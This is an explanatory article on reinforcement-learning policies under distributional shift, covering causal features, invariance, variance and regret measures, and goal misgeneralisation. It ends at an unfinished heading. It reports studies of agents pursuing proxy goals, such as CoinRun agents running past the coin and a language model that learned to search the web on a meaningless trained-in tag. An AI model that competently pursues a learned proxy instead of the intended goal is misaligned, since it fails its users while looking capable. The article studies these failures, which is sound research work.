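# Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Policies to Distributional Shift, and Whether Causal Structure Reduces Performance Variance

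## What a policy, a distributional shift and a causal feature are

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers use it to control robots, to play games such as Go and to train language models. The program learns in one set of conditions and then has to work in others, where it may perform poorly despite a good training score. It can fail by relying on something that accompanied reward in training but did not cause it. Researchers in causal reinforcement learning try to prevent this by making the program's decisions depend on what causes reward.

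Suppose designers train a warehouse robot by rewarding it for reaching its charging dock. In every training run, the dock is under a bright lamp, and the robot learns to reach the dock nearly every time. In a second warehouse, the lamp and the dock are at opposite ends of the hall, and the robot drives to the lamp and stops there.

### Policy, reward and return

The robot is the agent and the warehouse is its environment. At each step the robot receives an observation (here a camera image) and takes an action (a command to its wheels). OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online course, defines a state as a complete description of the world and an observation as one that may omit information. A policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. It may fix one action for each observation or assign probabilities to several. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network,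 and training adjusts the network's parameters.

The reward is a number that arrives after each step. Suppose it is 1 when the robot touches the dock and 0 otherwise. One attempt from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the total reward in an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that touches the dock at step 20 gets a return of about 0.82, and one that takes until step 40 gets about 0.67, so faster routes score higher. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. This is the average return over the episodes that the policy produces in the training environment, which include none from the second warehouse.

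Policy-gradient methods run the current policy, record the returns and adjust the parameters to make actions that lead to higher return more probable and the rest less so (OpenAI, *Vanilla Policy Gradient*). The standard algorithm of this family is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it to make several updates from one batch of experience without the destructively large changes that this can cause. PPO takes the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result 1, this clipping averaged 0.82, against −0.39 with no limit. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) ranks PPO among the most popular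 algorithms that learn from the current policy's own experience, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) takes it as the starting point for work on language models. Clipping limits how much a policy changes in one update, but has no bearing on whether the policy heads for the lamp or the dock.

### Why training reinforces the lamp

As long as the lamp hangs over the dock, "drive to the lamp" and "drive to the dock" produce the same actions and the same returns, so the policy gradient cannot favour one over the other. Which one the network learns probably depends on which object is easier to detect in a camera image, and a bright lamp is easier to find than a low grey box. Reaching the lamp is then a proxy goal, meaning one that earns nearly the same reward as the intended goal in training but calls for different behaviour elsewhere.

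Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, deliberately produced this kind of failure. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model on 500 factual questions, for which web search helps, and 500 mathematics problems, for which a Python interpreter helps. In one run, they put a meaningless tag that looked like a web-index label before every factual question but no mathematics problem. They then tested the model on school-level mathematics problems with and without the tag. It searched the web on 40.1 per cent of the tagged problems and 0.9 per cent of the untagged ones. A model whose training did not include the tag searched on 1.5 per cent of the tagged problems and 0.1 per cent of the untagged ones.

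Accuracy barely changed, at 83.0 per cent with the tag and 84.4 without, because the model could ignore a useless search and still answer correctly. The score alone would therefore not have revealed the change. A different cue, an instruction to put the final answer between markers, lowered accuracy on the same problems from 93.4 per cent to 81.6.

The shortcut did not always form. When Yang and colleagues attached programming-themed cues to the mathematics problems instead, the model made little extra use of Python on factual questions. It had also made almost no progress on the mathematics during training, and they suggest that a cue influences the model only where it has learned to use the tool well. The evidence comes from a few cues in an artificial setting, but it fits how policy gradients work. A cue gains influence when the actions that accompany it produce above-average returns,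 and a model that is not improving has few such actions to reinforce.

A distributional shift is a difference between the conditions that generated the training experience and those in which the policy is later used. Moving the robot to the second warehouse is one such shift. Repainting the shelves would be another, but the robot would probably still perform well. Its performance suffers when a shift breaks the link between lamp and dock, and identifying which links can break requires a way to write down what causes what.

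### Observing and intervening

The usual tool is a structural causal model. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2024) defines it as having four parts: a set of variables inside the model, a set of background factors outside it, an equation that computes each inside variable from its direct causes, and a probability distribution over the background factors. A causal graph leaves out the equations and probabilities and shows only the causal links, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

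For the robot, three variables will do: the dock's position $D$, the lamp's position $L$ and the reward $R$. Say the dock stands at the left or right end of the hall, equally often, and that an electrician always hangs the lamp above it. To keep the robot's own choices out of the picture for a moment, say also that it always stops at the left end. The equations in training are:

$$D := \text{left or right, by a coin toss}$$
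$$L := D$$
$$R := 1 \text{ if } D = \text{left, otherwise } 0$$

The graph is $L \leftarrow D \rightarrow R$. The dock's position $D$ determines both the lamp's position $L$ and the reward $R$, and no arrow joins the lamp to the reward.

An observer who selects the episodes in which the lamp hung on the left will find that the robot earned its reward in all of them, so $P(R=1 \mid L=\text{left}) = 1$. Suppose an experimenter instead moves the lamp to the left end, wherever the dock happens to be. This is an intervention, written $do(L=\text{left})$, and it replaces the equation for $L$ while leaving the other equations unchanged. The dock is still on the left only half the time, so $P(R=1 \mid do(L=\text{left})) = 1/2$. Moving the lamp to the right end also gives one half, so moving the lamp makes no difference to reward.

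| | Chance of reward when an observer finds it on the left | Chance of reward when an experimenter puts it on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | 1 | 1 |
| Lamp | 1 | 1/2 |

The gap between the two columns can be wide enough to reverse a decision. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic where doctors give treatment A to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment B to everyone else. Age runs from 0 to 1. Patients recover under A if their age is below 0.4, and under B if it is below 0.4 minus a fixed amount, here set at 0.1. In the clinic's records, nobody recovers on A and 37.5 per cent recover on B. If doctors assigned the treatments regardless of age, 40 per cent would recover on A and 30 per cent on B. A looks worse in the records because doctors gave it only to people too old to recover. For a learner that cannot see age, age is a hidden variable, meaning an unobserved quantity that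 affects the reward and may also affect what the agent observes.

A robot that learns by trial and error can still have this problem, because it intervenes only on its own actions. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Reinforcement Learning* that most studies allow agents no other kind of intervention, which makes it hard to learn the causal relationships behind the data. The robot learns what its wheel commands do, but it never does the experiment that would separate the two explanations of its success, which is to move the lamp.

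### Causal features, spurious features and invariance

A causal feature, such as the dock's position, is an observed feature that influences reward through a mechanism we assume stays the same across environments. A spurious feature predicts reward in training without causing it, so the link can break, as it does for the lamp. The history of scurvy, as Deng and colleagues tell it, fits both definitions. People once thought the acidity of citrus juice prevented the disease, but vitamin C did. Acidity and vitamin C went together until people began heating the juice to purify it, which destroyed the vitamin, and the juice stopped working.

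Invariance is the property that the relation between chosen features and reward is the same in every environment. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$P_e(R \mid \phi(S), A) = P_{e'}(R \mid \phi(S), A) \quad \text{for all environments } e, e'$$

where $S$ is the state, $A$ the action and $\phi(S)$ the features that the designer has chosen to keep. If $\phi(S)$ is the dock's position, the equation holds across both warehouses, since stopping at the dock earns the reward in each. If it is the lamp's position, the equation fails: stopping at the lamp always pays in the first warehouse and never in the second.

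The link between causes and invariance was known well before reinforcement learning researchers took an interest in it. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) state in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* that the distribution of any outcome, given all of its direct causes, stays the same when someone intervenes on any variable other than the outcome itself.

Both qualifications matter in practice. If charging also requires mains power and the designer leaves power out of $\phi$, the relation between the dock and the reward will differ between a warehouse with a reliable supply and one without. If the owner starts rewarding the robot for reaching the loading door, the reward equation itself changes, and no set of the old causes will predict the reward.

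Causal features are also hard to identify from a single training site. Peters and colleagues note that when the environments do not differ, more than one set of features can pass the invariance test. In the first warehouse, both the lamp and the dock pass. Telling them apart requires either variation in the training data or knowledge from outside it.

Some features without causal influence still predict well after a shift. *Adaptive-CaRe* (Bhasker, Kolbinger and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for medical prediction, includes an artificial data set with two features that do not cause the outcome. One is a consequence of the outcome, like a symptom, and the other is spurious. In training, both centre on 2 for patients with the outcome and −2 for patients without it, and the sign of either one predicts the outcome correctly about 98 per cent of the time. In the test data, the symptom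 works as before, but the spurious feature becomes noise and its sign is right half the time. The robot's counterpart to the symptom would be a hum from the dock's transformer. The hum does not cause the reward, but it goes wherever the dock goes, so a policy that ignored it would lose useful information.

### What "causal regularisation" covers

Regularisation means adding a term to the training objective that makes some solutions more expensive than others. In place of the average error alone, training minimises

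$$\text{average error} + \lambda \, \Omega$$

where $\Omega$ measures whatever the designer wants less of and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts. The ordinary kinds aim at complexity. An L2 penalty keeps parameters small, an L1 penalty drives some of them to zero, and dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. None of these gives much reason to expect the dock over the lamp, since "drive to the lamp" is no more complicated a rule and may well be a simpler one. There is an exception of sorts. Janzing (2019), in *Causal Regularization*, argues that L1 and L2 penalties can reduce the distortion from a hidden common cause in linear models, even with unlimited data. But the right strength is hard to choose, because the usual method of checking predictions on held-back data does not help.

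Causal regularisation is a penalty or constraint added during training that pushes a policy or reward model to depend on causal features. Authors use the term for rather different things.

Some methods penalise differences between training environments. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2022), a paper on predicting users' choices, adds a term that discourages predictions from varying across environments. For the robot, this would require training in several warehouses where the lamp hangs in different places relative to the dock.

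Other methods restrict the inputs. *Causal Regularization* (2017), an earlier paper with the same title as Janzing's, predicts heart failure using small penalties on variables that are likely causes and larger ones on the rest. *Enhancing Model Robustness and Fairness with Causality* (2021) also sets separate penalties for causal and spurious features. Bhasker and colleagues penalise the prediction's sensitivity to every feature outside an estimated set of robust predictors. The most extreme version deletes the lamp from the camera image. All of these methods require a person or an algorithm to sort the features correctly beforehand.

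Another group of methods corrects the reward itself. Developers of language models often train a reward model, a network that learns from human preferences to score responses, and use its scores as the reward. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the factors that should determine this score from those that should not, such as the length of a response. Similarly, if the robot's reward came from a light sensor, a policy that maximised that reward perfectly would still park under the lamp. Changing the policy's inputs would not help, because the sensor would still measure light instead of charging.

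Much of this work comes from prediction, where the model doesn't affect the data it learns from, whereas a policy's actions do. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) describes how an agent's own behaviour can create spurious correlations between observations and rewards. Success in predicting heart failure is therefore only weak evidence that the same methods will work for robots.

Two questions remain. The first is why policies degrade when their training reward correlates with things that do not cause it, of which the lamp is only the simplest example. The second is whether causal structure makes a policy's average return vary less between environments held out for testing. Invariance concerns the relation between features and reward, but return also depends on how long the robot takes to reach its destination, so a robot that ignores every lamp will still earn less in a hall twice as long. The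 definitions therefore do not support the claim by Da Costa Cunha and colleagues that a policy based solely on causal predictors is "inherently robust to distribution shifts".

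## Stating which shift the policy must survive and what "variance" means

No policy is robust to every distributional shift. A robot that heads for the dock wherever the lamp hangs may still fail on a wet floor, so researchers can't test whether it is "robust" until they specify which changes it must survive. The claim that causal structure reduces variance is similarly unclear because researchers use "variance" for at least three different quantities.

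### Which part of the interaction changes

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a single step of interaction, which consists of a state $s$, an observation $o$, an action $a$, the next state $s'$ and a reward $r$. The probability of the whole step is a product of five factors:

$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o \mid s)\,p(a \mid s,o)\,p(s' \mid s,a)\,p(r \mid s,a,s')$$

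A shift is a change in the mechanism behind at least one of the factors. The first factor counts separately only at the start of an episode, since later states follow from earlier ones.

| Component | What it determines | A change the warehouse robot could meet |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state, $p(s_0)$ | The situation when an episode begins | The lamp hangs at the opposite end from the dock |
| Observation mechanism, $p(o \mid s)$ | What the agent sees in a given state | Someone remounts the camera at a different angle |
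| Policy implementation, $p(a \mid s,o)$ | How the trained network's outputs become actions | The network runs on a cheaper chip that rounds its outputs |
| Transition dynamics, $p(s' \mid s,a)$ | What an action does | The wheels slip on a wet floor |
| Reward mechanism, $p(r \mid s,a,s')$ | What earns reward | The owner starts rewarding the loading door |

Under this scheme, the robot fails in the second warehouse because of an initial-state shift. The lamp has moved, but the camera, wheels and reward rule work as before.

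Data can change without a shift. A robot that is still learning visits different places from week to week, and obstacles that move by a fixed rule produce a new scene at every step, but no mechanism has changed in either case. A shift can also leave the observations looking the same. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left 70 per cent of the time and its camera shows the true side. Later it starts on the left only 30 per cent of the time, but the camera is mirrored. It sees "left" at the start of 70 per cent of episodes in both cases, so an engineer who monitored only those first images would not notice the shift until the agent moved.

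Authors also label the same change differently. Wibowo and colleagues count a repainted object as part of the initial state and a moved camera as part of the observation mechanism. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) put both kinds of visual change under observation in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Naming the change itself ("the camera is 20 centimetres lower") is safer than relying on the category.

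Some shifts are much easier to test than others. Of the 55 environments in the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 42 vary the state, 29 the observation, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. Only one varies the dynamics alone, and none varies the reward alone. Changes of reward are also awkward because the policy often needs some indication of the new goal. Without one, a robot cannot work out that it should go to the loading door, however good its causal features are.

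### When the change happens

The shift may happen between training and deployment, so that the policy must cope without further training. This setting is usually called out-of-distribution generalisation. The shift may also happen during operation, while the policy is still learning. This is called non-stationarity, and here the speed of recovery matters as well as the initial drop in performance. Some studies combine the two. One that Wibowo and colleagues classify this way trained policies in simulation, then tested them on a real pendulum with an extra weight, before and after further training.

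When a disturbance is present in both training and testing, the policy has had a chance to learn about it, which is not true of a disturbance that appears only in testing. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than sixty tasks, includes tests of both kinds. When noise was added to the observations or actions of a simulated running robot, standard algorithms lost performance faster if they had not been trained with the noise.

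For the warehouse robot, a usable specification would be that the policy is trained with the lamp over the dock and then run, with no further learning, in halls where the lamp and dock are placed independently and the camera, floor and reward are unchanged. Whether causal structure helps can then be answered for that shift, though the answer may differ for others.

### Five shifts in one gridworld

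Wibowo and colleagues found no existing study that changed each component separately during ongoing learning while keeping everything else fixed, so they set out to do this. They built a 30 by 30 grid with ten obstacles and one target, in which the agent sees only the cells around it. They trained PPO, A2C (a simpler policy-gradient method) and DQN, which learns a value for each action instead of adjusting action probabilities directly. Each run lasted 400 episodes. After episode 250, they changed one component and learning continued. They ran every combination five times.

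The changes were small. In one, the agent's starting position moved from the bottom side to the right side. In another, the obstacles began to move one cell per step, and in a third, the agent's view shifted by one cell along both axes. In the reward shift, the value for a move went from −0.0001 to −0.1, for an obstacle from −10 to −1, and for the target from +10 to +1. In the implementation shift, the program rounded the network's outputs before choosing an action.

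Before the change, the average success rates were about 96 per cent for DQN, 81 for A2C and 73 for PPO. The table gives the average success rate afterwards, with an adaptation score in brackets.

| What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 55.3% (0.449) | 72.4% (0.716) | 59.3% (0.569) |
| Observation mechanism | 44.0% (0.530) | 55.6% (0.578) | 75.6% (0.733) |
| Policy implementation | 86.7% (0.756) | 82.0% (0.736) | 80.7% (0.777) |
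| Transition dynamics | 80.4% (0.837) | 58.5% (0.446) | 45.8% (0.386) |
| Reward mechanism | 74.7% (0.657) | 62.6% (0.605) | 67.9% (0.544) |

DQN did best when the obstacles started moving and worst when the view slid, and PPO did the reverse. A2C did best with the new starting position. If only one shift had been tested, the recommended algorithm would have depended on which shift it was.

The adaptation score runs from 0 to 1:

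$$\text{score} = \frac{\sqrt{Z_{\text{final}}\,Z_{\text{end}}}}{1 + \frac{T_{\text{rec}}}{H}\,(1-\Delta_{\text{rec}})(1-Z_{\text{end}})}$$

$Z_{\text{end}}$ is the success rate at the end of the run, and $Z_{\text{final}}$ is the average after the shift, moved part of the way towards the average before it. $T_{\text{rec}}/H$ is the share of the post-shift period the algorithm took to return to 90 per cent success, and $\Delta_{\text{rec}}$ is the rise from its lowest point to the end. The adjustment in $Z_{\text{final}}$ is debatable because it rewards an algorithm for doing well before the shift. DQN succeeded in 44.0 per cent of episodes after its view slid, but its $Z_{\text{final}}$ is 0.644. The choice of measure also affects which algorithm ranks first. Under the implementation shift, PPO has the highest score but the lowest success rate of the three.

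These results concern relearning much more than immediate robustness. Each success rate is a moving average over the previous 50 episodes, so the first episode after a shift can change it by at most 2 percentage points. The reported immediate effects all fall within that limit, so they provide almost no evidence of how a frozen policy would perform. The study also used only one small environment, and Wibowo and colleagues note that several differences between the algorithms are small relative to the variation between runs. However, the reversal between DQN and PPO is large, and frozen policies show similar reversals in other work.

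### Robustness to one change and to another

In *RL-ViGen*, Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained eight methods that learn from images, each in a fixed scene, and tested them in altered scenes without further training. On tasks with a simulated robot hand, PIE-G, which uses image features learned beforehand from photographs, succeeded 60 per cent of the time after severe colour changes and 16 per cent after severe camera changes. SGQN, which identifies the pixels that matter for a decision, succeeded 32 per cent of the time after the colour changes and 51 per cent after the camera changes. Both had reached nearly 90 per cent in training.

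Success under one change does not reliably predict success under another, even when both affect the same component. Wibowo and colleagues class changes in weather and road layout as initial-state shifts. In a driving simulator, the method SVEA earned a return of 98 in mildly altered weather, slightly above its training level of about 90, but only 3.3 on unfamiliar road layouts.

In *Robust Gymnasium*, PPO controlling a running robot scored 5,751 without noise, 901 with noise on its observations, and 3,790 with noise of the same standard deviation on its actions. A good result with noisy actions would therefore have been a poor guide to performance with noisy observations. The scores don't prove that PPO is inherently more vulnerable to observation noise, because equal standard deviations need not be equally severe disturbances.

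These comparisons show that passing a narrow test doesn't establish broad robustness, though they don't show that broad robustness is impossible. Narrow tests are common. Wibowo and colleagues reviewed eleven studies of robustness or adaptation, chosen as illustrations, and found that none had tested a change in the observation mechanism or the policy implementation. If a causal method still works after a lamp is moved, that is evidence only that it is robust to moved lamps, and perhaps to similar rearrangements.

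### Three quantities called variance

Suppose engineers train a policy and test it in several held-out warehouses. If they run many episodes in one warehouse, the returns will differ because starting positions and wheel slip are partly random, and this spread is between-episode variance. If they repeat the training with a different random seed, they will get a different policy with a different average return, which is seed variance. Across-condition variance is how much one policy's average return differs between warehouses.

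Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, separate the first two and add a third, the fluctuation within a single training run. For each, they measure the width of the distribution and the average of its worst tail. The algorithms with the best median performance in their tests were not always the most reliable. Their scheme is good for deciding whether to trust a training procedure, but it has no separate measure of the spread between held-out environments. "Stable" can therefore describe something unrelated to that spread. Gu and colleagues found that RSC, a method designed to resist spurious correlations, had more stable rewards than two other methods on tasks where, for example, an object's position and colour changed together. This referred to the stability of the learning curve, and those changes were present throughout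 training.

Many papers do not report even the variance across seeds. *SoK* (2026), a review of 66 papers on reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, found that 38 discussed neither repeated training runs nor variance. Where papers do show error bars, these are often confidence intervals, which describe the precision of the estimated mean. In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, using five seeds instead of two reduced the half-width of the 95 per cent interval from about 90 per cent of the mean to 22 per cent, without making the algorithms any steadier.

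The law of total variance shows how the spread between episodes and the spread between conditions fit together. For a fixed policy with return $G$, tested in conditions $e$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(G) = \mathrm{Var}_e\big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid e]\big) + \mathbb{E}_e\big[\mathrm{Var}(G \mid e)\big]$$

The first term, across-condition variance, is the variance of the policy's average return across conditions. The second is the variance between episodes within a condition, averaged over conditions. The causal claim in this field concerns the first term. A policy that ignores the lamp should stop failing in the warehouses where the lamp is in the wrong place, but ignoring the lamp has no obvious effect on how often the wheels slip.

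Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, measured how such terms compare on a task of picking up a red ball on a small grid, scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. Reveron-Fonseca trained a small network without memory 30 times and tested each trained network on 64 held-out maps, three times per map. Chance within an episode accounted for about 54 per cent of the variance in a single result, differences in map difficulty for about 37 per cent, and particular runs suiting particular maps for roughly 8 per cent. Overall differences between training seeds contributed about 1 per cent, so a paper that reported only seed variance would have left out nearly everything relevant to new maps. These maps all came from the same generator, and a more drastic shift could well give other proportions.

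Variance across conditions should be calculated for each trained policy first and then averaged over seeds, because a company will deploy one policy and not the average of several. Suppose one training run produces a policy that always succeeds in warehouse A and always fails in B, and another run produces the opposite. Averaged over the two runs, the success rate is one half in both warehouses, so its variance across conditions is zero. Yet each policy has a variance of 0.25 across conditions, the largest possible for a success rate.

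### How a useless policy can have low variance

Here are three invented policies in four held-out warehouses, with a return of 1 for reaching the dock and 0 otherwise.

| Policy | Success rate in each warehouse | Mean | Worst case | Variance between warehouses | Variance within warehouses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives to the lamp | 0.95, 0.95, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.525 | 0.10 | 0.181 | 0.069 |
| Drives to the dock | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.001 | 0.126 |
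| Barely moves | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.048 |

The policy that barely moves has the lowest variance in both columns, but it is useless. Across-condition variance therefore has to be read alongside mean and worst-case performance, and lower variance is an improvement only if neither of these gets worse.

The dock policy also has more variance within warehouses than the lamp policy, because returns vary more between episodes at a success rate of 0.85 than at 0.95 or 0.10. Adding the two columns gives the total variance, which cannot distinguish a steady policy from an erratic one. When the return is always 0 or 1, the total variance is $m(1-m)$, where $m$ is the overall mean, so a policy that succeeded 52.5 per cent of the time in every warehouse would have the same total as the lamp policy.

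In published results, a policy's scores sometimes vary little across tests because it fails nearly every time. On the robot-hand tasks, the method VRL3 succeeded 90 per cent of the time in training, but scored 0, 0, 0 and 1.2 per cent in four tests with altered colours or moving backgrounds. PIE-G scored 65, 60, 66 and 56 per cent in the same tests. The standard deviation across the four tests is about 0.5 percentage points for VRL3 and 4 for PIE-G, and Wibowo and colleagues rightly read VRL3's result as persistent failure. The generalisation gap, meaning training performance minus test performance, can also mislead because, as Kirk and colleagues point out, a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero.

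### Why regret is fairer when conditions differ in difficulty

Variance in returns can also make a good policy look bad. A robot that drives straight to the dock gets a lower return in a long hall than in a short one. Its regret, the shortfall from the best achievable return in the same environment, is zero in both.

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) makes the equivalent argument for prediction. Some test distributions are noisier than others, so even the best model will make more errors on them. Subtracting the lowest achievable error on each distribution leaves only the error that a better model could avoid.

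The worst-case return has a similar defect, because one very hard condition can determine it. If no policy can earn more than 0.1 in a blocked warehouse, a policy that earns 0.1 everywhere ranks above one that earns 0.09 there and 0.9 in every other warehouse. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) proves that choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret avoids this mistake when success and failure are far enough apart and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. The rule then selects such a policy. Averaging over conditions gives no such guarantee. In the paper's example, it ranks policies that average 80 above one that averages 75 but always succeeds.

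The driving results from *RL-ViGen* show how much the choice of measure can matter. Over three levels of altered weather and one set of new road layouts, DrQ earned 32, 22, 23 and 16, and SRM earned 90, 63, 45 and 13. DrQ has the lower variance and the better worst case. Wibowo and colleagues call it comparatively consistent, but Yuan and colleagues suspect it had come to respond to different images with much the same actions. If the best score that any tested method reached in each condition (98, 65, 45 and 16) stands in for the best achievable return, SRM's largest regret is 8 and DrQ's is 66.

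That stand-in is crude. Regret is hard to measure mainly because the best achievable return is usually unknown. Engineers can estimate that return by training a separate policy in each held-out condition, used only for comparison. If that policy is mediocre, the estimate will be too low, and every policy compared with it will appear to have less regret than it does.

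## Testing whether the policy learned a proxy for the reward

High regret in a held-out warehouse shows that the robot failed there, but not how. It may have driven smoothly to the lamp, or it may have circled in a corner because its camera images were unlike any in training. Both failures can produce a return of zero, but they have different causes and need different fixes.

### Competent failure and loss of competence

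Driving smoothly to the lamp is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which the policy stays competent after a distributional shift but pursues something other than the intended goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They contrasted it with a failure of capability, in which the agent no longer behaves sensibly. They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous, because a competent agent can use its skills to reach very bad states, while an incompetent one only causes accidents. That ranking surely depends on the machine, since a forklift that loses control may do more harm than one that drives competently to the wrong place.

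Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to tell the two apart. They take the path $\tau$ that a policy follows and compare how well two kinds of explanation predict it:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d} p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The left-hand sum is the average probability, over possible goals $R$, that an agent pursuing one of them would take this path. The right-hand sum runs over "devices" $d$, fixed rules that choose an action from the current observation without pursuing a goal. The weights $\eta$ are the prior plausibility of each goal or device. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and the left-hand sum is, on average, larger than the right-hand sum.

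In tests on scripted paths in a 20 by 20 grid, the method gave a 99.99 per cent probability that a path was goal-directed when it led straight to the goal's former location, and about 7 per cent when it wandered at random unless it happened to cross a memorised route. The calculation soon becomes impossible in larger environments, so most experiments record only where the agent goes. The definition also doesn't specify what counts as "low reward", as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes, so a tester has to supply a reference value, such as the return of a random policy or a limit on regret.

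### Why a proxy can take hold

Langosco and colleagues give two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralisation. First, the training environment must be varied enough for the policy to learn skills that work elsewhere. Otherwise, the policy tends to memorise sequences of actions and will lack the skills to act competently in any new environment. Second, a proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but diverge from it at test.

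Most practical problems meet both conditions, because designers want skills that transfer, and complex environments contain many proxies. Even then, the policy may not learn the proxy. That depends mainly on whether the proxy is easier to learn than the goal. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it might be easier because its features are simpler or the network learns them more readily, as with the bright lamp, or because it is denser, meaning that the agent encounters it more often than the real reward. They compare this with evolution, which selects for descendants but has produced people who care more about food and love than about having them.

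### Coins, cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the effect by modifying games from Procgen, a suite that generates each level at random. They trained agents with PPO, typically on 100,000 levels, and tested them without further training.

| Game | Training levels | Change at test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | The coin is always at the right-hand end | The coin can be anywhere reachable | The agent runs to the right-hand end and often skips the coin |
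| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese can be anywhere | The agent goes to the top right corner |
| Maze with a line | The target is a yellow diagonal line, placed at random | The maze holds a yellow gem and a red diagonal line | The agent goes to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials |
| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | The agent collects all the keys before it opens the last chests |

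In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for touching the coin. An agent that runs to the right will touch some coins by accident, so the share of coins collected is hard to interpret by itself. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment, and their agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. A blind script that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. They think the trained agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava, and they show it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. They then used their company's proprietary method to train an agent that did go back for the coin, and it succeeded in 71.70 per cent of levels, only about 13 percentage points more than the agent that ignored it.

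Langosco and colleagues also varied the share of training levels in which the coin appeared at a random place. Random placement in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and larger shares reduced it further. Separating the coin from the end of the level helped, whereas the variation in layout and obstacles already present in the original training levels had not prevented the failure.

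Separating the proxy from the reward only slightly during training may not stop a policy from learning the proxy. In the cheese maze, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged that region. The agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, although the corner was by then an unreliable guide to the cheese's position. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, trained agents in similar mazes with a method meant to correct this error. These agents earned the maximum training reward for every size of region, but the method improved their test reward for only seven of the sizes, so training reward could not be used to tell where the method had worked.

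The gem result is the least secure of the four. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the game shrinks each image before the agent receives it, which erased the line in about half of the levels they sampled and the gem in about a fifth. In many trials, the agent may have gone to the gem because it was the only object visible. They built a simpler maze where both objects were always visible, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most still strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the line was green, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem. Screens make yellow by mixing red and green, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that each agent had learned, more or less arbitrarily, to detect its target through the red channel, the green channel, or both.

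Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in another maze. Across 12 agents, each trained to reach one kind of object, shape tended to influence the choice of new objects more than colour did. They trained each agent only once, so they could not measure how much its preferences depended on the seed. But the disagreement suggests that we can't assume a policy will favour colour or shape because another one did. It is also debatable whether going to the gem is an error. Neither object was the yellow line from training, so the choice is wrong only if the designers wanted lines.

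The keys are a different kind of proxy because they help cause the reward. Opening a chest earns the reward and uses up one key. Collecting every key is a good strategy when keys are scarce, but in the test levels half the keys are useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect keys after it had enough to open every chest, and it sometimes tried to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen. Restricting this policy to causal features would probably not have helped, since a key is a causal feature.

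### The actor and the critic learned different proxies

PPO usually trains an actor, which is the policy itself, together with a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation. The critic's estimates guide the actor's updates, so one might expect both to learn the same proxy.

In CoinRun, the actor apparently learned to move right, while the critic learned to value being next to the end wall. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable, and the actor ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. If it had shared the critic's proxy, it would have stopped there, where the critic's estimate was highest.

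A tester who inspected only the critic would therefore have mispredicted the agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues add that such a mismatch could cause goal misgeneralisation even if the critic had learned the true value of every situation.

### Why average return leaves the proxy in place

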